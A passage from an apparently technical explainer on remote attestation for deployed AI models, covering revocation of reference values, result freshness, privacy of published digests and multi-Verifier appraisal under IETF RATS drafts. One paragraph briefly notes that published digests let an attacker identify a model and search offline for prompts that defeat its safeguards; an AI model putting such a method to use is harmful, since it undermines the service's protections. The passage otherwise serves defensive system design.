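Revocation is the most direct method, but the CoRIM draft has no section on how to announce a revocation or how often Verifiers should check for one. Short validity periods are more dependable. With a seven-day period, a Verifier that received no news would stop accepting the weights within a week. A one-day period would shorten that to a day, but the developer would have to issue a new manifest or tag list every day. A replacement tag is a questionable choice because its purpose in the draft is to correct errors in a tag, and the old tag's file digests were correct.

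A developer can withdraw several releases at once by setting a minimum security version. Suppose it has endorsed the digests of releases 1.0 and 1.1 as security versions 2 and 3. It can then publish an endorsement for the whole Example-70B class that sets the minimum to 3. The draft allows a minimum in the claims set but treats it as a fixed value when matching other endorsements, so the policy has to compare each release's security version with the minimum.

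None of these methods affects statements by other parties. The laboratory's test result still applies until the laboratory withdraws it, and a customer who copied the digests into its own policy still accepts them. People can also keep using downloaded weights, whatever the developer withdraws.

An Attestation Result issued before the withdrawal may also remain in use. Under RFC 9334, a result is fresh only if the Verifier used the latest policy, endorsements and reference values. The RFC acknowledges that these can always change just after the Verifier issues a result, so a Relying Party has to choose how old a result it will accept. If the operator renews its result every hour, the law firm could send contracts to the flawed model for up to an hour after its Verifier learned of the problem.

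Suddenly withdrawing reference values can also cause an outage, because every server running release 1.0 fails its next appraisal. For a less urgent flaw, the developer can publish values for a corrected release and a warning about the old one, then withdraw the old values after operators have had time to switch.

### What published digests reveal

Reference values can help attackers. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) recommends paying attention to the confidentiality of reference values, endorsements and policies because they can give insight into a system's defenses. *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), an Internet-Draft, gives the example of a list of firmware and software versions, which an attacker can use to choose known vulnerabilities to try.

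Anyone can hash public models and look for a match with a published digest, though nobody can reconstruct 141 gigabytes of weights from one. A company that sold an unmodified open-weight model as its own would reveal this by publishing the digests. An attacker who identified the model could download it, search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and then use them on the service.

The file sizes in a CoSWID tag can reveal roughly how large a secret model is. For example, 30 files of 4.66 gigabytes each suggest about 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The developer can leave the sizes out.

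Short texts are easier to guess than weights. If an attacker knew all of a system prompt except a four-digit discount code, they could find the code by computing at most 10,000 hashes. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and sharing that value only with people allowed to check the prompt.

Publishing a manifest could also reveal a model release to competitors in advance, because Verifiers need the new model's reference values before its servers start. A developer can instead send the values only to selected Verifiers, and may first ask a Verifier to attest to its own state.

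### Several Verifiers for one service

Some companies may not want to share their reference values with an outside Verifier. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the RATS group, lists this as one reason to divide an appraisal among several Verifiers. Another is that one Verifier is unlikely to have the knowledge to check every component of a complex machine, especially as its parts change. The draft gives an AI model as an example of a workload that could have its own Verifier, separate from the one for the hardware platform.

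In the draft's hierarchical pattern, a lead Verifier coordinates the others:

1. It receives the Evidence for the whole system and checks the signature, if there is one.
2. It splits the Evidence by component and sends each part to the appropriate Verifier.
3. Each of those Verifiers returns a partial result.
4. The lead Verifier combines the results and may apply its own policy.

For the example service, the law firm could choose the lead Verifier, while Intel, Nvidia and the model developer each checked their own components. The developer's list of accepted digests would stay on the developer's Verifier. The lead Verifier's operator could still work out the list gradually, because the lead Verifier receives the digests in the Evidence and the results showing which ones pass.

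The lead and component Verifiers fully trust each other in this pattern. If the model developer also runs the service, it reports the digests, supplies the expected values and judges whether the two match. The law firm then has little more than the developer's word about the model. An independent evaluator that received the values in confidence could run the model's Verifier instead.

Deshpande and colleagues also describe a cascaded pattern, in which each Verifier checks the parts it knows and passes the Evidence and the results so far to the next. Every Verifier in the chain receives the Evidence for the whole system, so Nvidia's Verifier would also receive the digest of the operator's system prompt. The hierarchical pattern is therefore better for private configurations.

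Dividing the appraisal makes some endorsements harder to use. The laboratory's test result depends on the weights, the prompt and the tools together. If one Verifier receives Evidence only for the weights and another only for the prompt, neither can confirm all five digests. The lead Verifier receives the Evidence for every component, so it would have to process the laboratory's endorsement itself and check that the partial results support those digests.

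Version 01 of the draft, which the IETF posted on October 30, 2026, does not specify message formats or how a lead Verifier finds the others. Until there are standard protocols, companies that want to divide an appraisal will have to agree on these details themselves.
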